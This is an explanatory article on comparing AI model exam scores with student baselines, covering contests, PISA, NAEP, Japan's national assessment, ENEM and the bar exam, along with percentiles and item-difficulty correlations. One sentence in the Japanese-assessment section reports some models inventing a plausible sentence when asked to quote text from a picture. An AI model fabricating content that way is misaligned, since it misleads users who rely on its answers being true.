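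A model can fail on such an item because it misreads the diagram or because it reasons badly from it. *Math Blind*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, tried to separate the two causes with questions about the diagrams themselves, such as which shapes they contain, how many there are and how they relate. According to Croteau and Heffernan's summary, general-purpose models scored close to zero at locating elements of a diagram precisely. Models that perceived the diagram poorly tended to rely on the text instead. Relying on the text would do little harm on the problem about angle PQR but a great deal on the one about the ant.

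### A contest in which scores fall with age

In another contest, the International Championship of Mathematical and Logical Games, model scores are lower on problems for older contestants. *Can Large Language Models Win the International Mathematical Games?* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,183 problems from the contest's Italian test papers. Contestants compete in seven age groups, from eight-year-olds to adults over 25, and write their own answers instead of choosing from options. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4o and of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers tested only on text.

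| Age group | o3-mini, text-only | GPT-4o, text-only | GPT-4o, figure-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 83.8% | 61.7% | 25.2% |
| 11–13 | 82.0% | 50.1% | 20.4% |
| 13–15 | 81.7% | 46.2% | 17.8% |
| 15–18 | 80.6% | 43.8% | 14.8% |
| 18–20 | 79.2% | 42.3% | 12.9% |
| 20–25 | 77.1% | 35.0% | 10.2% |
| Over 25 | 73.3% | 33.0% | 10.9% |

How the organisers build the papers probably explains much of the contrast with the Kangaroo. They write one numbered list of problems and give each age group a section of it. In 2017, contestants aged 11 to 13 did problems 1 to 10, those aged 13 to 15 did 1 to 12, those aged 15 to 18 did 3 to 14, and those aged 18 to 20 did 5 to 16. The average problem in the dataset belongs to about three age groups, so age group is close to a position on a single scale of difficulty. Kangaroo organisers instead put together a paper to suit each pair of grades, and the kind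 of problem changes along with the difficulty.

The share of problems with figures also changes less in this contest. It is about 52% for the youngest group, 32% for ages 18 to 20, and 44% for the oldest group. Weighting GPT-4o's accuracies on problems with and without figures by these shares gives an overall score of about 43% for the youngest group and 23% for the oldest. A change in the mix of items turned a decline into a rise on the American Kangaroo papers, but it can't do so here.

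Cocchieri and colleagues compared the scores of six models that accept images with those of students in the 2024 Italian national finals. All six models scored below the average finalist aged 11 to 13, yet one of them, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking, matched the top finalists aged 18 to 20. The researchers attribute this to the topics tested. The test for ages 18 to 20 had only 12 problems and suited the model's strengths in algebra and geometry, while tests for the younger group tend to have more logic and counting problems.

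Someone who saw only one of these results would place the same model either below a twelve-year-old or among the best young adults. According to the paper, 11-year-olds outperform some of the strongest models, but those children had reached a national final. An average 11-year-old might well have scored below the models.

### Whether the weakness persists in newer models

These breakdowns all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear whether the models of late 2026 are still weak on young children's pictures. The 2025 Kangaroo set that Dekoninck and colleagues built is the most relevant newer test, because it covers all six grade groups and models have to read everything from an image. The problem of repeated information remains, because a model that can read the printed text still doesn't need the figure if the text describes it completely.

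The set was retired partly because of saturation, which suggests that overall scores are now high, but a high overall score can hide a weakness in one age group. If the youngest group has 24 of the 168 items, as it does on the American papers, a model could miss a third of that group's items and still score 95% overall. A better test would be to give current models a new paper for grades 1 and 2 and report their accuracy separately on the items that can't be solved without the picture.

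### What a grade label measures

The grade printed on a paper reflects the organisers' judgement of what children of that age have learned in school, how much they can read, and how long they can concentrate. Many six-year-olds are still learning to read, which is probably why their papers rely heavily on pictures. The pictures help children understand the problems, but they made the problems harder for the models of 2024. In the Mathematical Games, the average problem is 62 words long for ages 8 to 10 and 88 words long for adults over 25. The extra reading may slow a child down, but it is trivial for a language model.

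Maturity also matters, and its effect changes with age. On the American paper for grades 1 and 2, first graders averaged 58.8% between 2020 and 2024 and second graders 67.6%. The difference between grades 11 and 12 was only 0.7 points. Some of this narrowing may reflect which students still enter the contest at 17, but a grade is not a fixed unit of ability. A model that moved up one grade at the bottom of the range would have improved much more than one that did so at the top.

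The labels aren't consistent between countries either. In the English-language papers used by *Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs*, the "Ecolier" level is for ages 8 to 10, while the French "Écoliers" level is for ages 10 and 11. The "Junior" level starts at 14 in one and 15 in the other. A claim that a model performs at Junior level would therefore refer to different ages depending on which country's papers were used.

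Saying that a student "performs at grade N" usually implies that the student can also do most of the work of earlier grades, because schools teach the material in order. Teachers already have to be careful with such labels, since a third grader can score as well on a third-grade test as a typical sixth grader would without having learned any sixth-grade mathematics. Language models learn from material for all ages at once, so there is even less reason to assume that a model that succeeds at one level will also succeed at the levels below it.

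GPT-4o's results on the American papers show how misleading the label can be. On text-only items, it did better than the students in grades 1 to 4, worse in grades 5 to 10 and about the same in grades 11 and 12. On figure-based items, it did much worse than the students in every grade. No single grade describes these results. They do support a much narrower claim, that on the text-only items in the 2020 to 2024 papers for grades 11 and 12, GPT-4o got about the same share right as the twelfth-grade entrants did.

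## National assessments and entrance examinations as baselines

The twelfth graders GPT-4o matched on text-only items had all chosen to enter a mathematics contest. Governments also test students who did not choose to enter a contest, and researchers have compared models with several of these cohorts. "Better than the average student" means something different for each cohort.

| Test | Who sits it | What the student stands to gain | The "average student" |
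|---|---|---|---|
| PISA | A sample of 15-year-olds in school | Nothing | A typical 15-year-old at school |
| NAEP | A sample of US students in grades 4, 8 and 12 | Nothing | A typical American in that grade |
| Japan's National Assessment of Academic Ability | Nearly all sixth and ninth graders | Little | A typical Japanese student in that grade |
| ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam | More than 4 million people who applied | A university place | A typical applicant |

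### Samples, effort and a falling average

The 2025 round of PISA tested 760,000 students to represent about 33 million, so each student represents roughly 43. In *International launch of PISA 2025*, OECD Secretary-General Cormann (2026) compared the method to an opinion poll. Like a poll, it can produce biased results when too many of the people selected don't respond. Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) reports that the OECD attached a warning to the US results. Too few US schools had responded fully for the OECD to rule out bias or tell whether the scores were more likely too high or too low. Only Albania's results were similarly uncertain.

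Even a perfect sample shows only how students performed on the day. They don't revise for PISA, and the result doesn't affect their grades, as the OECD's *Foreword* notes. Some presumably don't try very hard. Suppose students average 50% on five-option questions, and one in ten guesses at random and gets 20%. The other nine must then average 53.3%, so the guessing lowers the baseline by about 3 points. That would change whether a model scoring 52% beats the students, but not whether one scoring 90% does.

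Models have also outscored students who had a strong incentive to try. In *When AI models take the exam* (2025), five models averaged 8.75 out of 10 on the final exams of four clinical courses at a Spanish university, while the 442 enrolled medical students averaged 5.76. Because these were final exams, low effort is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The average student changes over time, as the Kangaroo cohort does. Average reading scores across OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which the OECD (2026) equates to about a year and a half of learning. Teacher magazine's *PISA 2025* gives the new OECD averages as 461 in reading, 463 in mathematics and 482 in science. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 100 points, a reading score of 489 would have been average in 2015 and at about the 61st percentile in 2025.

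### PISA items and the PISA scale

The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 35% of a set of PISA mathematics tasks in November 2022 and GPT-4 solved 40% in March 2023, while students averaged 51%. Both models outperformed the average student in reading and science. In mathematics, o3 could solve all 20 of the PISA word problems that Strohmaier and colleagues gave it by 2025, although these were a different set of items.

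PISA reports countries' results on a scale built with item response theory rather than as percentages. Most scores lie between about 350 and 650. In *PISA-BENCH*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) tried to place models on that scale. They collected 122 released items from 2012 and earlier, keeping only items with pictures. GPT-4o, the best of the 16 models they tested, got 71.0% right in English.

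To convert answers into PISA points, the researchers needed each item's official difficulty, which they could find for only some of the 122 items. They fitted the Rasch formula to each model's answers on those items, restricted ability to between −3 and 3, and treated that range as roughly 200 to 800 points, so one unit of ability equals about 100 points. On the English items, GPT-4o scored 576 in mathematics and 800 in reading, compared with US averages of 465 and 504 in 2022.

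GPT-4o's reading score of 800 shows only that it got every available reading item right and so reached the researchers' cap. The next-highest reading score in English is 718, so a single mistake probably lowers the score by about 80 points. The 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 800 and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 656, but that probably doesn't mean the smaller model reads better.

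The mathematics scores are less extreme but still imprecise. In the middle of the range they rise in steps (494, 510, 526, 542, 559), each apparently one more correct answer. Under the Rasch model, we can estimate the measurement error from the size of these steps. A step of about 16 points is 0.16 units of ability. The statistical information in the items is the inverse of the step size, about 6, so the standard error is 1/√6, or about 0.4 units. This equals 40 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 80 points in either direction. GPT-4o's score of 576 is clearly above the US average of 465, but the 526 scored by five other models might not be. Halving the error would take about four times as many items.

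Haller and colleagues write that the models did worse than humans in mathematics, but in their results 11 of the 16 scored above the US average on the English items. The comparison also depends on which country is the baseline. A score of 526 is above the US average but below the 552 that the paper lists for China. The 552 matches the 2022 result of Macao, a city of about 700,000 people, and is weak evidence about students in mainland China.

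The test also differed from the one students took. Haller and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase questions and write answer options where the original had none, and rewording can change an item's difficulty. The official averages also cover items without pictures. Released items could support a rough claim about where a model falls on the PISA scale if researchers kept the original wording and had official difficulty ratings for a large, varied set. PISA-Bench doesn't meet those conditions, and Haller and colleagues warn against reading its scores as evidence that models match or exceed students on the full assessment.

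They also checked for contamination by removing the pictures. The average accuracy of two small Qwen models fell from just under 60% to about 35%, so those two models hadn't simply memorised the answers to the text. The check doesn't show whether GPT-4o had memorised answers, since it may have had different training data.

### NAEP percentiles that nobody counted

NAEP's item percentages don't give percentile ranks directly, but in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) estimated these ranks for 11 models. They used 489 text-only, multiple-choice items, 249 in mathematics and 240 in reading.

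They first turned the proportion correct on each item, p, into a difficulty:

difficulty = ln((1 − p) / p)

An item that 80% of students solve gets a difficulty of −1.39, and one that 30% solve gets 0.85. A test taker with an ability of zero then has an 80% chance on the first item and a 30% chance on the second, so zero represents the average student. The researchers then estimated each model's ability from its own answers. To convert this to a percentile, they assumed that students' abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and looked up the share of the curve below the model. An ability of 1 gives the 84th percentile, and 2 gives the 98th.

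| Model | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 8 | Maths, grade 12 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 | Reading, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.5 | 95.1 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 86.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.8 | 85.2 | 79.5 | 99.7 | 96.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 89.0 | 70.8 | 79.5 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 68.3 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 85.5 | 23.9 | 42.4 | 88.6 | 72.3 | 71.6 |

The weak point is the assumed standard deviation of 1, a convention for fixing the scale that can't be confirmed from the item percentages. If students' abilities had a standard deviation of 1.5, a model with an ability of 1 would be at the 75th percentile instead of the 84th, and o3-mini's percentile rank in fourth-grade mathematics would fall from 98.9 to about 94. The assumption doesn't affect whether a model is above or below average, so the finding that the stronger models beat the average student is much more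 reliable than any particular rank.

The small number of items also limits the comparison. In twelfth-grade reading, o3-mini has exactly the same rank as LLaMA3.1-8B, a much weaker model on most benchmarks, so both must have got the same number of the 67 items right.

Srivatsa and colleagues also told the models to answer like an average student in a given grade, to test whether models could stand in for students when teachers try out new questions. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rank in fourth-grade reading from 98.2 to 5.2 but barely changed o3-mini's. A model's rank can therefore depend on its instructions as well as its ability, so comparing it with students makes sense only if the model, like the students, is meant to answer correctly.

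### Nearly every ninth grader in Japan

Japan's education ministry tests the whole of grades 6 and 9, which removes the problem of sampling. Some students are always absent, but there is no selection by interest or talent. Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, took all 44 ninth-grade items from 2022 and compared 11 models with 928,509 students. Twenty of the items were multiple choice, and two of the authors marked the models' answers to the other 24. Adding the two kinds of item together gives these overall scores:

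| | Science (21 items) | Mathematics (14 items) | Japanese (9 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 49.7% | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 82% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% | 86% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 68% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 93% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 68% | 44% |

None of the 11 models reached the student average in Japanese, though one more correct answer would have put the best of them above it. The test's content explains much of the gap. One task was to write kanji characters from dictation, which Japanese children practise for years, and every model failed it. Another showed a handwritten character and asked why it looked unbalanced. When an item asked for a sentence quoted from a picture, some models made up a plausible one. These tasks are part of the Japanese curriculum, but a low score on them doesn't mean that a model understands Japanese less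 well than a 15-year-old.

The human baseline is extremely precise, but the models' scores are not. There are only 14 mathematics items, so each answer is worth about 7 percentage points. The marking adds more uncertainty. For GPT-5's ten open answers in mathematics, the reported average and agreement statistics imply that one marker accepted all ten and the other only seven. When GPT-4o did the marking, it accepted six. The researchers retyped the exam pages as clean text with separate image files, so the models did not have to read the crowded layout that students saw. However, the prompt for multiple-choice items did not include the full text of the options by default, which may have lowered the models' scores.

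The ministry's reports classify students' answers by type, so they show how students failed as well as how many did. One item asks students to prove that two even numbers differing by 4 always add up to a multiple of 4. The sum is 2n + (2n + 4) = 4(n + 1), and n + 1 is a whole number. Only 20.0% of students gave this answer with the complete reasoning, and another 2.0% gave an equivalent one that stopped at 4n + 4. Some students wrongly added the terms to get 8n.

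Another 19.6% left the item blank. Some couldn't do it, some may have run out of time, and others may not have tried, since the ministry uses the results mainly to guide policy and teaching. The models had instructions never to leave an answer blank, so part of their lead on written items may come from students leaving them blank.

### Applicants and exam candidates

ENEM applicants want a university place, so most probably try hard. *ALVORADA-BENCH* (Godoy, 2025) compared 20 models with applicants on the 2024 exam. All 20 beat the average applicant in languages, humanities and natural sciences, and only the weakest, GPT-4.1 Nano, fell short in mathematics. o3 got every languages item right and at least 94% of the items in each of the other areas.

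The models and the applicants may not have answered the same set of questions. Godoy took the applicants' results from an earlier study and used a language model to remove questions that needed a graph, map or diagram. If the applicants' averages cover the full exam, the models answered a set that was easier for them, because many were particularly weak at interpreting figures. Godoy also notes that the exam papers are public and calls the models' accuracies upper bounds on how well they would do with unfamiliar questions.

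An ambitious student also has to beat applicants who are better than average. *ALVORADA-BENCH* includes the entrance exams of two engineering institutes, ITA and IME. The models averaged 86.2% on ENEM questions, but 68.1% on ITA's and 61.4% on IME's. Godoy gives no student results for those two exams, so it is unclear whether 68.1% on ITA's would be a poor score or good enough for a place.

Studies using two national chemistry exams reached opposite conclusions. Yacobson, Schleifer and Bar-Dov (2026) gave 120 multiple-choice questions in Hebrew from a national high-school matriculation exam to ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three did significantly worse than the comparison group of more than 139,000 students. Pictures and multi-step reasoning made questions harder for the models. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence large language models' performances* (2025), Claude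 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on a South African high-school chemistry exam, Gemini 51% and ChatGPT Plus 47%, while the candidates averaged 46%. The researchers marked the chatbots' answers with the same rubric used for the candidates.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below the students in one country and 19 points above them in the other. The exams differ in language and content, and the candidates may differ just as much. Chemistry is optional in Israeli high schools, so those students had chosen to study it in depth. As with the American and Catalan Kangaroo entrants, both groups would have to answer some of the same questions to show how much of the reversal comes from differences between the candidates.

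### GPT-4 and the bar examination

Godoy's introduction repeats one of the best-known claims about a model's exam results, that GPT-4 passed the bar exam in the top 10%. The Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for lawyers in many US states, splits its 400 points evenly between multiple-choice questions and written tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a simulated result of 298 points and described this as "a score around the top 10% of test takers".

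In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of that percentile. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report gave no source for this one. An early draft by the researchers who ran the test mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

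But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters do much worse. In February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore recalculated GPT-4's rank against other groups.

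| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | | |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Repeaters also make up about 23% of July candidates nationwide, so the rank drops again when they are left out. Martínez had no list of scores for the last two groups and assumed the scores follow a bell curve. The last rank is also slightly uncertain because the paper's abstract gives it as about the 48th percentile and its table as the 45th.

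GPT-4 can score higher than most candidates but lower than most of those who pass. Suppose that 31 of 100 first-time candidates fail, and that GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, including all 31 who failed. It then outscores only 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%.

The researchers who ran the original test reject the lower figure, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. But the makeup of the February cohort is documented, so the 90th percentile can't describe bar candidates in general. Which of the other ranks is best depends on the claim. Saying that GPT-4 passed requires no percentile, because the pass mark is a fixed score. Saying that it does as well on the exam as qualified lawyers once did requires comparing it with only the candidates who passed, and its obvious weakness in that comparison is the written part. Martínez also questions how the original researchers marked the essays, so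 even the 15th percentile may be wrong.

### Papers from 2026

New exam papers reduce the risk of contamination. *LiveK12Bench* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) collects 200 Chinese high-school papers published in 2026, with 2,114 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. It labels the questions March and May, so this set predates that year's Gaokao, the national university entrance exam held in June.

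GPT-5 scored 79 out of 100 when only its final answers counted, and 53 when the researchers also marked its reasoning and efficiency. Marking the reasoning makes the test closer to a real exam, since teachers give marks for working. However, the efficiency measure rewards a model for producing less text on the way to a correct answer. Students have a time limit, but they don't lose marks for using more scrap paper. A score of 53 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for GPT-5 as it would for a student. The paper also doesn't compare the models with a student cohort, so the 79 could be ordinary or outstanding.

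A new exam paper has no national baseline until the authorities release the results. Researchers can get both fresh questions and a student baseline by testing a model on the day of the exam, saving its answers, and waiting for the official score distribution. For written answers, they would also need markers who apply the official standard.

A model's percentile on an entrance exam depends on who took the exam. India's JEE has two stages, and only the best candidates from the first may sit the second, so a model at the 50th percentile in the second stage would be near the top in the first. Chinese provinces rank their Gaokao candidates separately, so "the top 1%" refers to one province's candidates. Many people take Korea's CSAT after leaving school to try for a better university. The bar exam also has repeaters, but those who retake the CSAT are often strong students.

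### When models reach the top of the scale

A perfect score, such as o3's on the ENEM languages items, leaves no room to measure further progress and does not show that the model never fails on such material. If a model answers 40 out of 40 items correctly, its true success rate on similar items could still be as low as about 93%, at the 95% confidence level.

Results for single items remain useful for longer. They show how impressive a perfect score is, because solving 20 items that 41% of students solve is a greater achievement than solving 20 that nearly everyone solves. They also help researchers find questions that most students answer correctly but a model gets wrong. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested three models on 21 questions about relative motion that 267 first-year physics students had answered, running every question 30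 times on each model. On one question that 87% of the students got right, GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off chose the wrong answer 97% of the time.

The researchers suspected that the word "comoving" was causing the failure, so they ran the question again with "attached" in its place. Physicists use "comoving" as a technical term, but a student who has never seen it can still guess its meaning from the picture. A model could fail this question almost every time and still score 95% overall, because one wrong answer out of 21 lowers the total by less than 5 points. The failure looks odd because students scored 87% on the question. Without that baseline, the question might simply have seemed hard.

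## Whether questions hard for students are hard for models

GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, nearly always failed a physics question that 87% of students got right. To find out how common such mismatches are across a whole test, researchers correlate the proportion of students who answered each item correctly with the model's result on that item. The model's result is either 1 or 0 for right or wrong, or the share of several runs in which it was right. The Pearson correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1, is positive if the model tends to do better on the items that students find easier, and near zero if there is no such tendency.

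On the invented four-item test, the shares of the five students who answered each item correctly were 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, and the model missed only the second item. The correlation between the students' success rates and the model's results is −0.26. The correlation for Dev, one of the students, is even lower, at −0.45, because he missed the easiest item and solved the hardest. A negative correlation therefore doesn't show that the model solves problems differently from people. Four items are too few for the coefficient to mean much, and one person's answers need not follow the group's.

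This correlation concerns which questions are hard for the model itself. Researchers have also asked models to predict which questions students will find hard, and to imitate students by answering as they would. These are separate abilities. A teacher who can solve every problem in a textbook may not know which ones students will find hard, or be able to imitate their mistakes convincingly.

### Five measures on the American Kangaroo papers

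Cherian and colleagues compared the answers of GPT-4o, Gemini-Pro and Claude-3 Sonnet with five measures of each question on the American Math Kangaroo papers. The table gives the average, lowest and highest coefficients across the three models and twelve grades.

| Measure | What it records | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion correct | Correct answers as a share of attempts | 0.13 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
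| Discrimination | Proportion correct in the top fifth of students minus that in the bottom fifth | −0.07 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Point weight | The organisers' own rating, coded so that a higher number means an easier item | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Entropy | How evenly students' choices spread over the five options | −0.13 | −0.26 | 0.10 |
| Time taken | Whether students spent more or less than the median time on the item | −0.07 | −0.27 | 0.14 |

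The paper's abstract says that there is "no significant correlation" between the abilities of models and children. Its analysis section describes the correlation more accurately as weak and mostly confined to the higher grades. These are the coefficients for the proportion correct, with one figure for each of the two grades that take a paper:

| Grades | GPT-4o | Gemini-Pro | Claude-3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
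| 1, 2 | 0.14, 0.16 | 0.23, 0.27 | 0.11, 0.13 |
| 3, 4 | 0.15, 0.17 | −0.05, −0.06 | 0.09, 0.11 |
| 5, 6 | −0.09, −0.05 | 0.01, −0.01 | 0.08, 0.06 |
| 7, 8 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.06 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| 9, 10 | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.21, 0.19 | 0.16, 0.16 |
| 11, 12 | 0.20, 0.26 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.25, 0.18 |

By the usual convention, a correlation coefficient is statistically significant if one at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time when the true correlation is zero. With n items, the threshold is roughly 1.98/√(n − 2 + 1.98²). That is 0.18 for each pair of grades up to grade 4, which has 120 items over the five years, and 0.16 for each older pair, which has 150.

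Eleven of the 36 coefficients are clearly above the significance threshold and three more lie on it, all of them positive. The two grades in a pair share the same items and model answers, so it is fairer to count the 18 combinations of model and paper. Six have a clearly significant coefficient, while chance alone would produce about one. Combining all six papers gives a correlation of about 0.14 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Gemini-Pro and 0.14 for Claude-3 Sonnet, each with a margin of error of about 0.07. So there is a correlation, but it is weak. If the proportions correct roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.14 means that GPT-4o solved about 48% of the items in the half that students found easier and 37% of those in the harder half.

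The entropy results support much the same conclusion. High entropy means that students disagreed about the answer, which usually happens on hard items, so a negative correlation with correct model answers means that the models failed more often where students disagreed. The entropy coefficients are nearly the same size as those for the proportion correct but have the opposite sign, as one would expect if both reflect difficulty. Cherian and colleagues, however, take the negative coefficients as a sign that the models are not confused by the problems that divide children.

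A similar doubt affects the time measure. The paper concludes that models do better on problems that take children longer, and calls this surprising. That conclusion is right only if the researchers gave slow items the lower number, and the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

Because the correlation with discrimination was negative, the researchers suggested that models do better on items whose answers need little reasoning. A simpler explanation is that many items were too easy to discriminate much, since students got about 64% of them right on average. A model that does slightly better on easy items will therefore do slightly better on items with low discrimination.

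### The Catalan repeat

Torres-Camps and colleagues repeated part of this analysis with the Catalan contest records and could not reproduce the American pattern. Their coefficients for the proportion correct tended to be negative at levels 2 and 3 and positive at levels 1 and 7, and they found no clear explanation. They used Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the items instead of the exact percentages. They coded the point weights so that a higher number means a harder item, which reverses the signs for that measure relative to the American study.

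With about 14 items per level, a coefficient must be above about 0.53 or below about −0.53 to be significant. Four of the 56 coefficients for the proportion correct (seven models at eight levels) pass that threshold, and chance would produce about three. Three of the four are between −0.54 and −0.57 and come from different models at level 3. Those models answered the same few items and may have failed the same ones, so the three coefficients aren't independent evidence. The fourth, 0.92 for Claude-4-Sonnet at level 1, is too large to be explained by chance, but no other model has a coefficient above 0.38 at that level.

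Even the larger coefficients are very imprecise. GPT-4o's coefficient at level 7 is 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.81. If the true correlation were 0.2, a sample of 14 items would give a significant result only about one time in ten, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require nearly 200 items. GPT-4o's average over the eight levels is 0.05 with a margin of error of about 0.2, so the Catalan data neither confirm nor contradict the 0.14 found on the American papers.

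### How high the correlation could be

A correlation of 0.14 seems tiny if the natural comparison is 1, but no student would get near 1 either. Suppose that the proportions correct on a paper average 64% with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, and that one student's chance of solving each item exactly equals the proportion for the whole cohort. That student finds hard precisely what the cohort finds hard. But the student's actual answers are only right or wrong, and luck affects each one. The expected correlation is

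0.18 / √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.375

By this standard the models' correlations on the American papers are about a third of what a typical student's would be. The items the models failed differed considerably from those the students failed, but less than the raw coefficient suggests. Running a model many times on each item and using its success rate would remove some of the noise.

The ceiling effect lowers the coefficient further. If a model solves 95% of the items and misses exactly the 5% that students find hardest, its errors match student difficulty as closely as possible. Yet its correlation would be only about 0.47, assuming the proportions of students answering each item correctly follow a bell curve. At 99% correct, the highest possible value is about 0.27. The correlation is undefined for a model that solves every item, as o3 did on the 20 PISA word problems. Correlations may therefore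 be falling in newer models only because those models miss fewer items.

Mixing figure-based items with text-only ones can even reverse the sign. Torres-Camps and colleagues found that the Catalan students did better on figure-based items than on text-only ones, while capable models did worse. In this invented example, each row stands for the same number of items:

| Items | Students correct | Model correct |
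|---|---|---|
| Text-only, easier | 50% | 90% |
| Text-only, harder | 30% | 70% |
| Figure-based, easier | 70% | 50% |
| Figure-based, harder | 50% | 30% |

Within each kind of item, text-only or figure-based, the model does better on the items students find easier, but the correlation over all four rows is −0.32. American students did about equally well on both kinds, so a reversal is unlikely in their data, but the models' trouble with pictures could still weaken the correlation. The American coefficients are mostly higher in grades 9 to 12, where about half the items are text-only, though Gemini-Pro's result for grades 1 and 2 is an exception. Neither study reports separate correlations for the two kinds of item, which would be an easy way to check for this effect.

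### From low correlations to a different kind of reasoning

Cherian and colleagues concluded that the models' abilities seem to rest on a different type of reasoning from the one children build up. Torres-Camps and colleagues likewise suggested "fundamentally different modes of reasoning", although their figures didn't match the earlier ones. Both may be right, but a low correlation is weak evidence for a difference in reasoning.

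A student who missed the term on geometry, or one who can't see the diagrams clearly, will find different questions hard from the rest of the class, though neither reasons differently from the others. Models have similar gaps in what they know and see. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada et al., 2025) compared models with people on Japanese quiz questions. The models struggled more than people did when the answer had no Wikipedia entry or was a number. The Wikipedia result points to a gap in what the models had read.

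Researchers would need more direct evidence to show that models reason differently from students. They could compare which wrong answers students and models choose, or change one feature of an item and see whether it becomes harder for both.

### Finer measures of what models find hard

The probability a model gives to the correct option is a finer measure of how hard an item is for it than whether it answers correctly. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 90% on one item and 40% on another, the first is easier for it, even if it would choose the right answer on both. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) recorded the probability that each of 18 models gave to every answer option. They showed each item with the options in four different orders and averaged the results, because models can favour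 an option for its position.

The study used 549 NAEP items in reading, US history and economics, and 504 reading items from Cambridge English exams for language learners. Models matched students most closely on the easiest level of the Cambridge items, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. The correlations were generally weaker on NAEP items and varied from grade to grade. On some sets of fourth-grade history items, several models were more confident on the questions that students found harder. The models resembled each other much more than they resembled students, and larger models weren't clearly closer to students than smaller ones.

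These correlations are higher than those from the Kangaroo papers, but the finer measure may not be the reason, because the items are also very different. The models also had to choose a letter without any working. Different items might be hard for models that reason at length before answering.

Another way to get a graded measure of difficulty is to treat many models as a class of students. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models four sets of exam questions and fitted the Rasch formula to the results to estimate each question's difficulty for models. They then compared these estimates with the questions' difficulty for human test takers.

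| Exam | Items | Correlation with human difficulty | Items that at least 90% of models solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Medical Licensing Examination | 667 | 0.13 | 75.6% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 35.6% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 45.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 54.6% |

All four correlations are clearly above zero, given the hundreds of items in each set. The ceiling effect probably explains much of the low correlation for the medical exam, where three-quarters of the items hardly separate the models. But it can't explain all the differences between the correlations, because the SAT mathematics items show a stronger ceiling effect than the Cambridge items and have a higher correlation.

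When models and students disagree about which items are hard, the models almost always do well on items that students find difficult. Among the third of medical items that were hardest for students, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models. Items from the easiest third that fewer than half the models solved made up no more than 1.3% on any of the four exams. Failures like the one on the "comoving" question were therefore very rare on these exams, which depend much less on pictures than the Kangaroo papers do.

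### Predicting what students will find hard

Li and colleagues also showed the models each question with its correct answer and asked how difficult it would be. The Spearman correlation between these predictions and the real difficulty for students averaged 0.28 over all models and exams. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, ahead of the newer GPT-5 with 0.34. Most predictions underestimated the difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports the same tendency on a large reading and writing test, where GPT-4.1 again made the best predictions and GPT-5.4 underestimated the difficulty.

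The results of such tests depend heavily on the items and the prompt. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's predictions for SAT mathematics items correlated at 0.55 with their real difficulty. When Acquaye and colleagues asked the same model what percentage of students in a given grade would solve each NAEP mathematics item, the correlation was between 0.01 and 0.15. Ten smaller models did no better. The cause of the gap is unclear because the two studies used different items and only Li and colleagues gave the model the correct answers.

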